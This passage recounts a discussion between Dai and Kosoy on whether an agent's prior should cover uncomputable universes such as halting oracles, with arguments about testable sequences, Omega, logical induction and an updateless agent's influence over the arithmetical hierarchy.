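Dai raised a related problem with Kosoy's prior, which gives weight to universes that a program can print. Dai thought it should also cover uncomputable universes, such as one containing a halting oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any given program halts. One could build a wider prior from imaginary computers that consult such an oracle.

Kosoy saw no need, because the agent is itself computable and can't check such a hypothesis directly. She imagined an agent finding an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle. The agent gives it programs, and its answers agree with everything the agent can prove about them in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. She argued that the agent should conclude only that the artifact's answers match ZFC wherever ZFC has an answer.

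Dai changed the example so that the artifact always answers within a fixed time and gives reasonable answers even to questions ZFC can't decide. Kosoy would then suppose it uses a stronger theory than ZFC. Dai objected that any formal theory leaves some programs undecided, but this artifact always answers, so more testing should make each simple theory less likely and a true oracle more likely.

Kosoy eventually admitted that she had attacked the question from the wrong angle and offered a mathematical argument. In it, the artifact's answers form an infinite sequence x, which is testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and assign it probabilities that approach 1 if the sequence is x and 0 otherwise. She claimed that every testable sequence is computable. From some step onward, the probabilities for x stay above one half, while those for any other sequence later fall below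 it. A program can therefore find x by ruling out every wrong beginning. A halting oracle's answers are not computable, so no test of this kind can confirm that an artifact is one.

Computable hypotheses can also predict an oracle's answers surprisingly well. Someone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and then knows that the rest never will. That number takes about 20 bits to write down, and doubling the number of programs adds about one bit. An agent with Kosoy's prior would therefore predict the artifact well without ever believing in oracles.

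This supports Kosoy's view about prediction, but Dai was also asking what the agent should care about. An updateless agent that gives no weight to a universe will never act for the sake of anything in it. Kosoy held that only computable objects exist fundamentally and that the rest come from manipulating symbols. Dai pointed out that many mathematicians believe they are studying something real. He wanted much stronger arguments before anyone built her assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

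They also disagreed about whether an agent needs probabilities for halting. Dai gave the example of deciding whether to spend resources on a search that may never succeed. Kosoy replied that, with an upper semicontinuous goal, the agent only has to consider whether the search will succeed by some finite time, since a later success wouldn't make the search worthwhile. She also predicted that no computable object would ever deserve to be called "the probability that this program halts". Logical induction, published the following year, is at least a candidate. It gives "this program halts" a computable price on each day, although no program can compute the limits of all such prices.

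### Influence over uncomputable facts

It may seem strange that the agent could influence facts it can't compute. Will Newsome, a LessWrong contributor, raised this puzzle in response to Slepnev's plan to make a string more probable, but with the agent influencing Ω instead. In the toy language of four programs, Ω is 1 if all four halt. Suppose that the program 111, with a weight of 1/8, runs the agent and halts only if the agent answers "yes". The agent's answer then determines whether Ω is 1 or 7/8.

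Ω contains the answers to the halting problem. If we know that Ω is 7/8, we can wait until programs with a total weight of 7/8 have halted and conclude that the remaining program never will. The agent therefore influences what a halting oracle would report. Determining which programs halt when they can consult that oracle requires a stronger oracle, and questions about programs that consult the stronger one are a level higher still. These levels make up the arithmetical hierarchy. Since each level depends on the one below, the agent seems to influence all of them. Newsome found this confusing because he expected the first oracle to screen the agent off from the higher levels.

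The two ideas are compatible. The agent influences the higher oracles through the first oracle's answers, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem influences the contents of the large box through the prediction. Christiano saw no problem with such influence. Another reply was that an agent controls something more powerful than itself only if it can predict how its possible actions would affect that thing.

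Let S be any statement from high in the hierarchy, and define U as 1 if "the agent answers yes, and S" is true, and 0 otherwise. If S is true, U depends on the agent's answer, and if S is false, U is 0 whatever the agent does. The agent may never find out whether S is true, but it can still choose "yes" because it can prove that "yes" is at least as good as "no". If U is instead 1 when "the agent answers yes exactly when S is true" holds, the agent has to know whether S is true, or at least have a good estimate of its probability, to do better than guess.
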